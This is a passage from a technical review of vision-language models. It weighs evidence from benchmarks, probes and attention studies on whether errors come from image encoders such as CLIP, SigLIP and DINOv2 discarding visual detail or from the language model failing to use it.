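Image-only training needed a much larger encoder to match SigLIP. At 224 pixels, a Web-DINO encoder with 7 billion parameters averaged 55.2 percent and a SigLIP encoder with 0.4 billion averaged 55.4 percent, though SigLIP had processed more than five times as many images. Web-DINO reached 59.9 percent at 518 pixels, while SigLIP reached 60.0 percent and SigLIP 2 reached 62.0 percent at only 384 pixels.

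### What the benchmarks reward

An encoder can have a higher benchmark average for reasons that have little to do with how much of an image it keeps. Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Cambrian-1* by training VLMs with 23 encoders and comparing their scores with blind baselines, the scores of the same VLMs without visual input.

Adding the image raised scores by less than 5 points on four benchmarks. These four make up the knowledge category, which Fan and colleagues also used, so a quarter of the average in both studies hardly depends on the encoder. On one of the four, MMMU, a VLM with CLIP and a VLM with SAM, an encoder designed to outline objects, both scored 34.5 percent in one training set-up, although SAM did far worse than CLIP on most other tests.

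Tests of reading text in images can also hide differences between encoders. In LLaVA's standard version of TextVQA, the prompt includes words that a separate text-recognition program found in the image. In the Prismatic experiments by Karamcheti and colleagues, adding these words raised DINOv2's score from 12.6 to 44.7 percent and SigLIP's from 40.5 to 55.8 percent. The gap shrank from 28 points to 11 because the language model could copy answers from the prompt that it hadn't got from DINOv2's features.

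Tong and colleagues also built a vision-centric benchmark, CV-Bench, because the existing ones were small. Its 2,638 questions cover counting, the relative position of objects, which of two objects is closer to the camera, and which of two objects is closer to a third.

In one comparison, SigLIP was the best encoder overall. On text and chart benchmarks, the best was a CLIP-type model that used a convolutional network and took images of 1,024 pixels a side. In a ranking that included nine caption-trained encoders, DINOv2 came tenth overall but fifth on vision-centric tasks.

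To see whether more VLM training would help DINOv2, Tong and colleagues increased the number of instruction examples from 737,000 to 5 million. They also tried training the encoder along with the rest of the VLM. Each category score below is an average over four benchmarks.

| Encoder, with 5 million examples | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen | 70.5 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
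| DINOv2, frozen | 63.0 | 48.7 | 20.5 | 49.3 |
| CLIP, trained further | 70.8 | 54.0 | 53.7 | 51.2 |
| DINOv2, trained further | 65.8 | 50.3 | 21.4 | 52.0 |

With further training, DINOv2 overtook CLIP on vision-centric tasks by less than a point, but it barely improved at reading. More than half of CLIP's lead in the overall average comes from tests on text and charts, so the two encoders would score much closer together on a benchmark suite with fewer reading tests.

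Which encoder ranks higher depends on the test. Fan and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate the distance to each part of a scene from frozen features. In the more accurate of two set-ups, the error was 0.298 with DINOv2 and 0.469 with SigLIP 2, so depth was easier to recover from DINOv2's features. But on vision-centric questions, some of which are about depth, the VLM scored 61.0 percent with SigLIP 2 and only 55.3 percent with DINOv2.

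A caption-trained encoder may score higher partly because the test suits it. The questions are in words and mostly concern things that people also mention in captions, such as objects and text. An encoder trained on captions represents this content in a form that a language model can learn to use from relatively few examples. Its higher score is good evidence that it is useful in a VLM, but weak evidence that it keeps more of the image.

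### Fine-grained categories

General benchmarks also contain few questions that require telling similar species or models apart. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) tested VLMs on 5-way multiple-choice versions of four image classification datasets, including ImageNet and a set of flower species. Two VLMs that both averaged about 48 percent on general benchmarks scored 77.3 and 58.1 percent on these tests.

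Replacing LLaVA's CLIP encoder with a larger CLIP-type encoder trained on filtered data raised scores by 4.5 points on the classification questions and 1.2 points on general ones when the connector was first trained in a separate stage. Without that stage, the classification score rose by 2.8 points and the general score fell by 2.5. Replacing the language model instead, from Vicuna to Qwen2, raised both scores by more than 7 points. On general benchmarks alone, the better encoder would seem to make little difference.

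Several VLMs also scored much lower on these questions than their own encoders did when matching images to category names. Molmo, for example, scored 68.4 percent, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7 percent. A VLM's score can therefore greatly understate what its encoder provides.

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark that tests the encoders' features directly as well as the VLMs' answers. It contains about a million questions and 280,000 images from 13 datasets, covering subjects from birds and cars to skin conditions. To test the features, Yu, Xie and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them and also used feature similarity to search for images of the same category.

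Contrastively trained encoders did better than BEiT3, which learned to reconstruct hidden content, and than Qwen-VL's encoder, which learned by generating text. Yu and colleagues conclude that contrastive training makes fine categories easier to distinguish.

Yu and colleagues count DINOv2, which learned without captions, among the contrastive encoders, so this isn't evidence that captions help. A CLIP-type encoder trained on more than ten times as many images did no better than DINOv2. The result suggests that learning to match whole images to captions, or to other crops of the same image, separates similar categories better than reconstruction or text generation does. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so the loss may not explain all the difference. Size alone seems to matter little, since a small DINOv2 was 8.1 points more accurate on bird species than a larger BEiT3.

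In the benchmark's tests of LLaVA, linear classifiers were on average 3.4 points less accurate after the connector than before it. For birds, accuracy fell from 79.8 to 73.2 percent. When Yu and colleagues retrained the connector with text that named the exact species, accuracy rose to 75.1 percent, so part of the drop came from training data that described the birds too vaguely.

For specialized images, the features again contained more information than the answers showed. A linear classifier on LLaVA's features correctly classified 94.8 percent of remote sensing images, while LLaVA correctly answered 60.3 percent of multiple-choice questions about them. For photos of aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL showed the opposite pattern, with 62.1 percent for the classifier and 94.8 percent for the answers. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, because the classifier had to pick from all categories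 while the VLM had only a few options.

### Freezing the encoder or training it further

An encoder trained with the VLM can learn to pass on details it used to discard. So comparing encoders trained this way shows which one is the better starting point, not which one originally kept more detail.

The two large comparisons gave conflicting results on whether such training helps. Karamcheti and colleagues found that it made their VLMs significantly worse (p = 0.00381). CLIP's RefCOCO score fell from 64.1 to 42.6 percent and its TextVQA score from 44.5 to 38.3 percent. Tong and colleagues found that it helped most encoders in most categories. CLIP's overall average rose from 50.5 to 52.9 percent and its score on chart questions from 37.8 to 47.7 percent.

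The papers disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. The largest losses in the Prismatic experiments were in localization, and *Cambrian-1* doesn't test whether models can predict box coordinates. Tong and colleagues also trained the connector on 1.2 million captioned images first, but this probably isn't what prevented the damage. When Karamcheti and colleagues trained the connector first, the RefCOCO score fell even further, from 60.5 to 19.2 percent, although the scores for general questions and reading text fell by only about 2 points. They suggest that their training data may have been too limited or too uniform, or that training a model to generate text may not lead its encoder to keep fine visual detail.

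### Adding DINOv2 to a caption-trained encoder

If caption training discards spatial detail, adding an encoder trained only on images might restore it. For each image patch, Karamcheti and colleagues joined DINOv2's vector to the one from CLIP or SigLIP. The language model received the same number of tokens as before, each computed from both encoders. In this comparison, CLIP used 336 × 336 pixel images and SigLIP used 384 × 384 pixel images.

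| Benchmark | CLIP | CLIP + DINOv2 | SigLIP | SigLIP + DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 65.3 | 71.1 | 61.4 | 73.9 |
| RefCOCO+ | 58.8 | 64.8 | 55.8 | 67.3 |
| RefCOCOg | 59.9 | 65.3 | 56.8 | 67.9 |
| OCID-Ref | 44.2 | 47.7 | 41.5 | 52.8 |
| TallyQA | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| POPE | 87.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| AI2D | 54.4 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| VQAv2 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
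| TextVQA | 49.7 | 15.7 | 54.9 | 52.2 |

With SigLIP, the improvement across all benchmarks was significant (p = 0.00164). Karamcheti and colleagues reported gains of 5 to 10 percent on localization and challenge tasks (VSR, TallyQA, POPE and AI2D). In their detailed scores, localization improved far more than the challenge tasks. It rose by 11 to 12 points in the table, or by 5 to 9 points when they padded photos to a square instead of squeezing them. Counting improved by about 2 points, and AI2D hardly changed.

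With CLIP, localization also improved, but there was no significant gain overall (p = 0.37) because the TextVQA score collapsed. CLIP's features can't have lost the text, since the connector still received all of them. If p is CLIP's vector for a patch and d is DINOv2's, the first layer of the connector computes

W₁p + W₂d + b.

Setting W₂ to zero gives exactly the connector of a VLM that uses CLIP alone. The combined model therefore had access to the text and could have matched CLIP's 49.7 percent, but training didn't find such a solution. Karamcheti and colleagues don't explain why this happened with CLIP and not with SigLIP.

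A gain is harder to interpret than this loss. DINOv2 may supply spatial detail that SigLIP's patch tokens lack, and Karamcheti and colleagues favour a similar explanation. Or SigLIP's tokens may contain the same detail in a form that is harder for the connector and language model to use. Either would explain why DINOv2 does so badly at localization alone but helps when combined with SigLIP, which can supply the link between words and objects that DINOv2 lacks. But adding DINOv2 also adds about 300 million parameters and widens the connector, which might help regardless of what DINOv2 had learned.

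Results from combined encoders also depend heavily on the connector. Tong and colleagues tested the same four encoders with different connectors. The score for text and charts was 27.1 percent with attention pooling, 50.1 percent when they joined the encoders' features patch by patch, and 55.5 percent with a new connector that repeatedly gathers features from matching regions of the image. A combination may therefore score poorly because of its connector rather than its encoders.

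Another way to measure an encoder's contribution is to remove it from a trained VLM. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) replaced one encoder's output with zeros and measured the change in accuracy. In the 8B version of Cambrian-1, which combines four encoders, removing SigLIP raised the vision-centric score from 56.7 to 65.8 percent and lowered the score for text and charts from 70.1 to 68.0 percent.

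This test shows how much a finished model relies on an encoder, which can differ from how much the encoder could contribute. Feeding in zeros can also disrupt the model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the features of all but one encoder in another VLM with zeros, its TextVQA score fell from 66.3 to 10.7 percent. When they used each encoder's average feature values instead, the score stayed at 66.0 percent. The large drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input, not from losing image information.

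Researchers can separate the effect of image-only training from that of extra capacity by replacing DINOv2 with a second caption-trained encoder. *Cambrian-1* includes such a comparison. ConvNeXt in the table is a CLIP-type convolutional encoder, in a larger (XXL) and a smaller (L) version.

| Combined encoders | Average | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, ConvNeXt-XXL | 54.5 | 49.9 | 51.3 |
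| SigLIP, ConvNeXt-XXL, DINOv2 | 54.5 | 48.9 | 52.4 |
| SigLIP, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 | 53.8 | 49.2 | 49.7 |
| SigLIP, ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | 54.5 | 51.0 | 49.9 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that adding DINOv2 helps, especially on vision-centric tasks. In the first two rows, adding it raises scores on those tasks by about a point and lowers scores on text and charts by about a point. In the last two rows, CLIP does as well as DINOv2 on vision-centric tasks and better on text and charts. These results give little evidence that DINOv2 adds something another caption-trained encoder can't.

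In the Prismatic experiments, adding DINOv2 to SigLIP helped most on localization, but that gain may have come from the extra capacity. To test this, researchers would have to combine SigLIP with a caption-trained encoder of DINOv2's size and repeat the localization tests.

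## Whether the language model uses the visual information it receives

When a VLM gives a wrong answer, its patch tokens may still have contained the needed detail. Researchers can check this by running a simple readout of the encoder's features and the whole VLM on the same images. If the readout succeeds where the VLM fails, the encoder kept the detail, and the failure must come from a later part of the model or from a part of the task that the readout didn't have to do.

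### Readouts compared with answers

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on six vision-centric tasks, using four of the VLMs from the Prismatic experiments, each with a different encoder.

Three of the tasks involve matching points between two pictures. The first has a marked reference point, and the second has four marked points labelled A to D. In low-level matching, both pictures show the same scene in different light or from a different angle. In semantic correspondence, they show two objects of the same kind, and the right point is on the same part, such as the left ear of each cat. In object affordance, the right point is on a part with the same function, such as a handle. The readout compares the encoder's features at the marked points and picks the option whose features have the highest cosine similarity to those at the reference point, so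 it needs no training.

The other tasks are to identify which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings matches a third in style, and which picture in a set shows a different object. Fu and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate depth from the frozen features for the first task and compared features directly for the other two.

Each cell in the table gives three scores in percent: the readout, the VLM, and the VLM's blind baseline.

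| Task | Chance | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 | 63.2 / 24.6 / 24.0 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 | 39.1 / 30.4 / 31.5 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 | 29.5 / 17.1 / 14.9 | 24.8 / 14.7 / 16.0 |
| Closer object | 50 | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8 | 84.0 / 66.3 / 61.2 |
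| Art style | 50 | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 | 76.1 / 53.8 / 43.9 | 74.4 / 42.7 / 42.8 |
| Different object | 32.5 | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7 | 58.7 / 32.0 / 30.7 |

The readout beat the VLM in all 18 comparisons. Giving the VLM the image raised its score by more than 6 points in only two comparisons, both on art style. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the image lowered the VLM's score on low-level matching, although the readout got 81.9 percent right.

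The VLMs also tended to choose the same letters with and without an image. This can push scores below chance, because a model that always answers "A" is right only as often as "A" is the correct answer. On object affordance, SigLIP's readout scored 10 points higher than the VLM but was only at chance, so this result is not evidence that SigLIP's features contain the answer.

DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it was never the best. Fu and colleagues therefore warn against judging encoders by VLM scores. The ranking of the VLMs is unreliable here, though, because the matching and art questions come from BLINK, which has only 100 to 200 questions per task. At that size, a score near 30 percent has a margin of error of 6 to 9 points, but the gap between 81.9 and 17.0 percent is still far too large to be chance.

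### What only the VLM has to do

The matching tasks require less of the readout than of the VLM. Fu and colleagues located the marked points themselves and took the features at those coordinates. The VLM has to find the markers, read their labels, work out which one is the reference, compare the points and name a letter. It could compare the points perfectly and still fail at another step.

The markers' appearance affects VLMs, but not a readout that has the coordinates. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine VLMs on semantic correspondence and relative depth with 16 marker styles. Changing the style shifted accuracy on the same questions by up to 21 percent. Smaller label text lowered two models' accuracy on semantic correspondence by more than 10 percent, and changing the markers from red to blue changed how the models ranked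 on relative depth.

The VLM may also have received less detail. Fu and colleagues joined the pictures into one image for the VLM, whose encoder takes 224 by 224 pixels. If two square pictures share that space side by side, each gets 112 by 112 pixels, or 64 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A readout that encoded each picture separately would have had 256 patches per picture.

Joining the pictures can't be the only problem, at least for finding the different object. Fu and colleagues also gave that task to three VLMs that accept several images at once. These models scored 32, 34 and 43 percent, so only one was clearly above chance. Three widely used VLMs whose developers had trained the encoder along with the rest of the model also generally did worse than readouts of their own encoders.

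For SigLIP, the readout and the VLM may use different encoders. The appendix to *Hidden in plain sight* lists a readout encoder with 16-pixel patches and 256-pixel images, while the Prismatic VLM uses SigLIP's 400-million-parameter encoder with 224-pixel images.

Karamcheti and colleagues, who built these VLMs, froze only the encoder and trained the connector and the language model together. Fu and colleagues incorrectly state that the language model was frozen too.

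The comparison with the readout is still valid despite this error, because the VLM used the original encoder. But the error changes how to interpret the result. A frozen language model might have failed only because it had never learned to use image features, whereas this one had trained on 665,000 examples and still hadn't learned these comparisons. The error also affects two of the paper's interpretations. The four VLMs contain four differently trained language models, so the encoder isn't the only reason their scores differ. And the preference for certain letters, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the original language model, may have come from the training on images.

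### Following the detail through the language model

Fu and colleagues repeated the matching and art-style readouts on the image tokens after the connector and throughout the language model. Accuracy mostly did not fall. The main exception was DINOv2, for which accuracy on object affordance and art style dropped sharply in the language model's last layer. Fu and colleagues suggest that this layer prioritizes producing words.

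The detail therefore survives at the image positions almost to the end. But the model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, so attention has to carry the information there. A readout at the image positions can't show whether attention does this.

An experiment on PaliGemma, another VLM, also suggests that image tokens change little between early and late layers. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) overwrote the image vectors in three late layers with those from three early layers. The model's output barely changed, diverging from normal by an average of 0.20. Doing the same with the text vectors gave a divergence of 34.23.

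To test whether the wording of the questions caused the poor results, Fu and colleagues added one, five or ten trainable vectors to the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples of each task. This improved results only slightly, and using more than one vector made little further difference.

They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with 16.7 million trainable parameters in every case. Tuning the language model raised accuracy most on most tasks. It also made the choice of letters more balanced. Fu and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones:

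TV = ½ Σ | share of the model's answers − share of the correct answers |,

where the sum runs over the letters. If each of four letters is correct equally often and the model always says "A", the distance is ½ × (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75.

| Version of the VLM | Semantic correspondence | Low-level matching | Art style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.337 | 0.494 | 0.259 |
| Encoder tuned | 0.393 | 0.500 | 0.474 |
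| Connector tuned | 0.391 | 0.364 | 0.118 |
| Language model tuned | 0.078 | 0.121 | 0.071 |

A balanced distribution of answer letters doesn't by itself show that a model uses the image, since random answers would be balanced too. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that it does, and also shows that the language model is the most effective place to intervene. But the gain doesn't show that the untuned model failed at the comparison itself. After tuning, the language model attended more to the markers and their labels, so part of what it learned may have been how to find them.

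### A probe without the coordinates

A fairer readout would use only the information the model has when it answers. *Seen but Unsaid* trains such a probe on the vector at the position where the model produces its answer letter, without giving the probe any coordinates.

In the first task, the model has to match random closed curves between two images. The second image contains exact copies of the curves in new positions. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41 percent of the questions correctly. A readout given the coordinates got 100 percent. It was nearly perfect even on the encoder's output, because the copies have identical pixels. The probe at the answer position got 64 percent.

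The fairer readout shrinks the gap from 59 points to 23, and correcting for the model's preference for certain letters leaves 21. The match had reached the answer position on many questions that the model got wrong.

But the model doesn't seem to use the signal the probe finds. Deleting the probe's directions from the vector, or amplifying them by a factor of two or four, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. As Belinkov warns, a probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer.

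Semantic correspondence fails at a different point. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 43.8 percent of these questions correctly, and the probe at the answer position got 43.3 percent. A readout given the coordinates was 16 points more accurate than the probe, so the detail is in the image tokens but doesn't reach the position where the language model produces the answer.

A VLM encodes the two images separately, so any comparison between them has to happen in the language model's attention. *Seen but Unsaid* traces this comparison to 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B (a head is one of the many attention operations that each layer runs in parallel). Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on squiggles and 32 on matching points in the same scene. Doing the same to any of the 13 other sets of heads tested lowered accuracy by no more than 4 percentage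 points.

These heads also depend on the drawn markers. In the first image only the reference point has a marker, and much of the attention from even the wrong options in the second image went to it. When the first image had identical markers at the points that matched the wrong options, the attention from those options moved to those points instead.

Training only these heads on 2,000 questions raised accuracy on semantic correspondence from 43.0 to 71.2 percent. The encoder didn't change, so its features must already have contained enough information to reach 71.2 percent. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers gave 67.7 percent, so choosing these particular heads added only 3.5 points.

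### Matching things that have names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *VLMs Need Words* that a language model can fail to compare details it receives because VLMs turn visual details into words and compare the words. This works for a bicycle pedal but not for the joint between two tubes of the frame, which few people could name.

They sorted about 23,000 questions on semantic correspondence by whether the reference point has a common name. They also made two artificial tests. One compares ten familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, with squiggles. The other compares celebrities that the VLM recognizes with AI-generated faces. Each model answered both directly and after written reasoning. The readout compared the vectors at the marked places, using whichever layer of the language model worked best.

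| Qwen3-VL-8B matching | Direct answer | After reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without names | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Recognized celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| AI-generated faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The model did much better with things that had names. Reasoning helped more with named parts, and it lowered accuracy on squiggles by 19 points. In its written reasoning, a smaller Qwen3-VL model identified a point as the nose cone of an aircraft, then looked for the nose cone in the second picture. For squiggles, it wrote descriptions such as a "roof-like" structure at the top, and these led it to the wrong shape.

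The readout was also less accurate for things without names, so part of the difference arises before the model answers. Shahgir and colleagues therefore measure how far the better of the two answers falls short of the readout. For object parts, the shortfall was 3.3 points with names and 13.7 without. For shapes, it was 0.1 and 29.0 points, although familiar shapes were too easy to show much of a shortfall. For faces, it was similar, at 7.6 and 8.4 points, but the celebrity test covered only ten people for this model.

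For object parts, much of the effect of names depends on whether the model reasons before answering. InternVL3.5-8B's direct answers fell short of the readout by about the same amount for named parts (22.4 points) and unnamed ones (22.9 points). When it reasoned first, the shortfall was 10.0 points for named parts and 16.7 for unnamed ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's shortfall was smaller for named parts even when it answered directly, at 14.8 points compared with 21.3 for unnamed ones.

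### Finding the words inside the model

Shahgir and colleagues looked for these words with the Logit Lens. A language model normally multiplies the vector from its last layer by a matrix U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The Logit Lens applies U to a vector from an earlier layer instead. The token with the highest score is the one the model would produce at that position if it skipped the remaining layers.

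In Gemma 3 12B, an image token from a picture of a star gave unrelated words such as "and" up to about layer 30. It then gave "triangle" and "pointed", followed by "star" at about layer 34 and "five" in the deepest layers. A token from a squiggle gave "legs".

To compare whole shapes, they collected the top tokens for every image token of each shape and calculated the Jaccard distance between the two sets A and B:

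D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one shape gives {star, pointed, black} and another gives {circle, round, black}, the two sets share one of five distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.8. From layer 4 on, the average distance was larger between familiar shapes than between squiggles, and larger between celebrities than between unknown faces.

This shows that the model's vectors for nameable things correspond to more distinct words, but not that the model uses those words to answer. The method is also unreliable in early layers, because training fits U only to vectors from the last layer.

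### Teaching names and teaching comparison

Changing which things have names is a more direct test. Shahgir and colleagues taught two VLMs names for ten squiggles, using ordinary words such as "brick", first names such as "John", or random strings. They trained the models only on single images with at most two shapes, so the models never practised comparing images. The models then had to match the squiggles across two images.

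| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| First names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary words | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every kind of name helped. Qwen3-VL-2B now reasoned that the reference and option D were both bricks, so D was the answer. However, the readout's accuracy also rose after this training, so the training had improved how well the vectors distinguished the shapes as well as giving the model words for them.

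Shahgir and colleagues also trained the models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of squiggle images. Qwen3-VL-2B then matched 98.7 percent of new squiggles correctly. Its accuracy on mazes of medium complexity rose from 28.6 to 90.5 percent, although it had not trained on any mazes. The model had apparently learned to compare shapes without naming them, since it had learned no names for these shapes and its Logit Lens words were less distinct than after training on ordinary names.

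The same training raised accuracy on unknown faces from 41.1 to 60.4 percent. On object parts, accuracy rose more for named parts (from 36.6 to 52.3 percent) than for unnamed ones (from 32.4 to 38.1 percent). This difference would be surprising if the model had learned only to compare without words. The model may also have learned the format of the task, which uses a reference label and four lettered options.

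### Do names explain the gap?

*Seen but Unsaid* disputes part of this account. It repeats the shape test with its own probe at the answer position and finds that the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is nearly the same for familiar shapes as for squiggles, differing by 1.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Names raised the accuracy of both the probe and the answers.

The results are compatible if names help the language model make the comparison but don't help it use the result. The readout in *VLMs Need Words* has the coordinates, so it skips the comparison that names make easier. The model's shortfall relative to that readout therefore combines failures to make the comparison with failures to use its result. The probe at the answer position isolates the failures to use the result.

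Results also depend heavily on the test format. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 99.7 percent of familiar shapes in one study but only 63 percent in the other, which used a different answer format and its own set of outlined shapes. In the second study, the model could name the reference shape and could find the letter of a named shape, and doing these two steps in sequence should have given about 82 percent.

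Both studies nevertheless agree that names raise accuracy. So when a VLM recognizes objects but misses their exact shape or position, the language model may be failing to use detail that the encoder kept. An encoder trained on captions, which name things, might also have discarded whatever has no name. For squiggles, the problem is clearly in the language model, since the features separate them well and training on matching nearly eliminates the errors.

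The lower readouts for unnamed parts and unknown faces suggest that the encoder may still contribute. These experiments can't show how much, because Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 both have caption-trained encoders. Repeating them with a VLM built on DINOv2 would help. DINOv2 is trained without captions, so any preference for nameable things in that model couldn't come from training the encoder on captions.

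### Answers that survive without the evidence

Another way to test whether a VLM uses visual information is to remove it and check whether the answer changes. *MIRAGE* (2026) removes the whole image. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were each more than half as accurate without images as with them.

High ratios are better evidence about the benchmarks than about the models' vision. Guessing gives 25 percent on questions with four options, so a model that scores 50 percent with images can reach a ratio of one half by guessing without them. Strong models can also answer many questions from general knowledge, whether or not they would use an image when a question required it.

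VLMs need the image to do well on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a photo. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLMs, which scored 94 to 98 percent with the image and 50 to 57 percent without it. They then altered only the object each question asked about. The table shows how often each VLM still answered "yes" to questions whose original answer was "yes".

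| VLM | Original photo | Object blacked out | Box around object blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Answering "yes" is sometimes reasonable when the object is blacked out. A black patch shaped like a baseball glove on a player's hand probably covers a glove. Blacking out the object's whole bounding box removes the outline, and "yes" answers become less frequent.

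Replacing the object is a better test, because the right answer is then "no" unless another one remains in the photo. All six models still answered "yes" to at least 27 percent of these questions. The largest Qwen3-VL model did no better than the smaller ones.

The models registered the change to some extent, since their preference for "yes" over "no" weakened even when they still answered "yes". Apparently the rest of the scene, such as a baseball field, supported a "yes" without the glove.

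These tests don't show which part of the VLM is responsible. Lan and colleagues suggest it is the encoder, because patch tokens from different regions become more similar in its deeper layers. But vectors can become more similar and still keep the information that distinguishes them, as the modality gap shows.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the VLM's predictions changed. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, the blur had almost no effect on 40 to 97 percent of the questions. Zhang then examined the encoders more directly, using 83 questions on which the blur had hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's predictions. Linear probes on the six VLMs' encoders distinguished blurred from clear images with 72 to 79 percent accuracy, while the VLMs' top answers changed on only 2 to 11 percent of the questions.

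Zhang concludes that the language model fails to use what the encoder detects, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The 83 questions were chosen because one of the models had hardly reacted to them, which partly explains the low rate of change. The probe's accuracy is also hard to compare with that rate, because the probe would get 50 percent by guessing, while the rate of change starts at zero.

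A probe can also detect blur from missing sharp edges, without any information about the object. The right answer often stays the same after blurring, because a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 89.5 percent of questions correctly in the fifth where blur affected it least, and all of them in the fifth where blur affected it most, so lower sensitivity went with more errors. On MMVP, the relationship was reversed.

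### Failing to see and failing to know

Some questions about an image also require knowledge that isn't in it, such as where an insect species lives, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with vision. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated errors of vision from errors of knowledge in four VLMs. They used about 2,100 questions on plants and animals and 4,900 on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, after removing every question that any of the models could answer without the image.

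They first tested recognition by asking, for example, "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?" To pass, the model had to say "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones. If it passed but had answered the original question wrong, they asked the original question again with the name included.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognized | 6–26% | 9–23% |
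| Recognized, correct only with the name in the question | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognized, wrong even with the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

The ranges cover the four models. The most common outcome was that the model recognized the subject but got the fact wrong even when given the subject's name, an error that a better encoder would not fix. For example, one model recognized the moth but gave its origin as the east coast of North America instead of Europe and Asia.

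The middle row is closer to the failures in the matching tasks. The model can recognize the subject and can produce the fact, but it doesn't connect the two without the name. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that offer an explanation, which is that the language model recognizes the subject of an image only in its later layers, after the layers that would have retrieved the fact.

However, the recognition test is lenient. The model has to recognize the right name but not produce it, and random guessing passes one time in 16. The wrong names were random choices from the same broad group, such as other mammals, so a model could pass with only a rough idea of the species. Some errors that Vo and colleagues count as missing knowledge may therefore come from missing visual detail.

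## Changing the training objective, or removing the encoder

If the contrastive loss makes CLIP and SigLIP discard detail that VLMs need, an encoder trained with a different loss should help, mainly on tasks that depend on that detail. Several teams have built such encoders, either by adding other losses to the contrastive one or by replacing it. A few VLMs have no separate encoder at all. The new encoders usually also differ in training data, image resolution or architecture, so a higher score may not be due to the change in loss.

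### The losses that SigLIP 2 adds

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept SigLIP's architecture and loss and added new training tasks in two steps.

From the start of training, a small transformer decoder reads the patch tokens and learns to caption the image, to predict the box coordinates of a region from a phrase describing it, and to describe a region given its coordinates. An object detector finds the regions using phrases from the web caption and a fixed list of object categories. The decoder's loss has the same weight as SigLIP's. The team discards the decoder after training and keeps only the encoders.

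The last fifth of training adds two losses that use no text and work much as they do in DINOv2. For self-distillation, the image encoder receives eight small crops and the teacher receives the whole image. For masked prediction, training hides half of the patches from the encoder. The teacher starts as a copy of the partly trained encoder, so its targets come, at least initially, from a network already trained on captions.

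To test localization, Tschannen and colleagues froze several encoders and trained a new decoder on each to find described objects in RefCOCO photos. These are the results for encoders of the "Large" size with 256 patch tokens:

| Encoder | Training tasks | Objects located |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Captioning | 60.6% |
| CLIP | Contrastive | 65.2% |
| SigLIP | Contrastive | 67.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | Contrastive, captioning, boxes, two image-only losses | 86.0% |
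| LocCa | Captioning, boxes | 88.3% |

The box tasks probably caused SigLIP 2's 19-point gain over SigLIP. Training on captioning alone gave a worse result than contrastive training, and LocCa, which has the box tasks without the other losses, did best. The test closely resembles one of the box tasks, so it may overstate how much better SigLIP 2 represents position in general.

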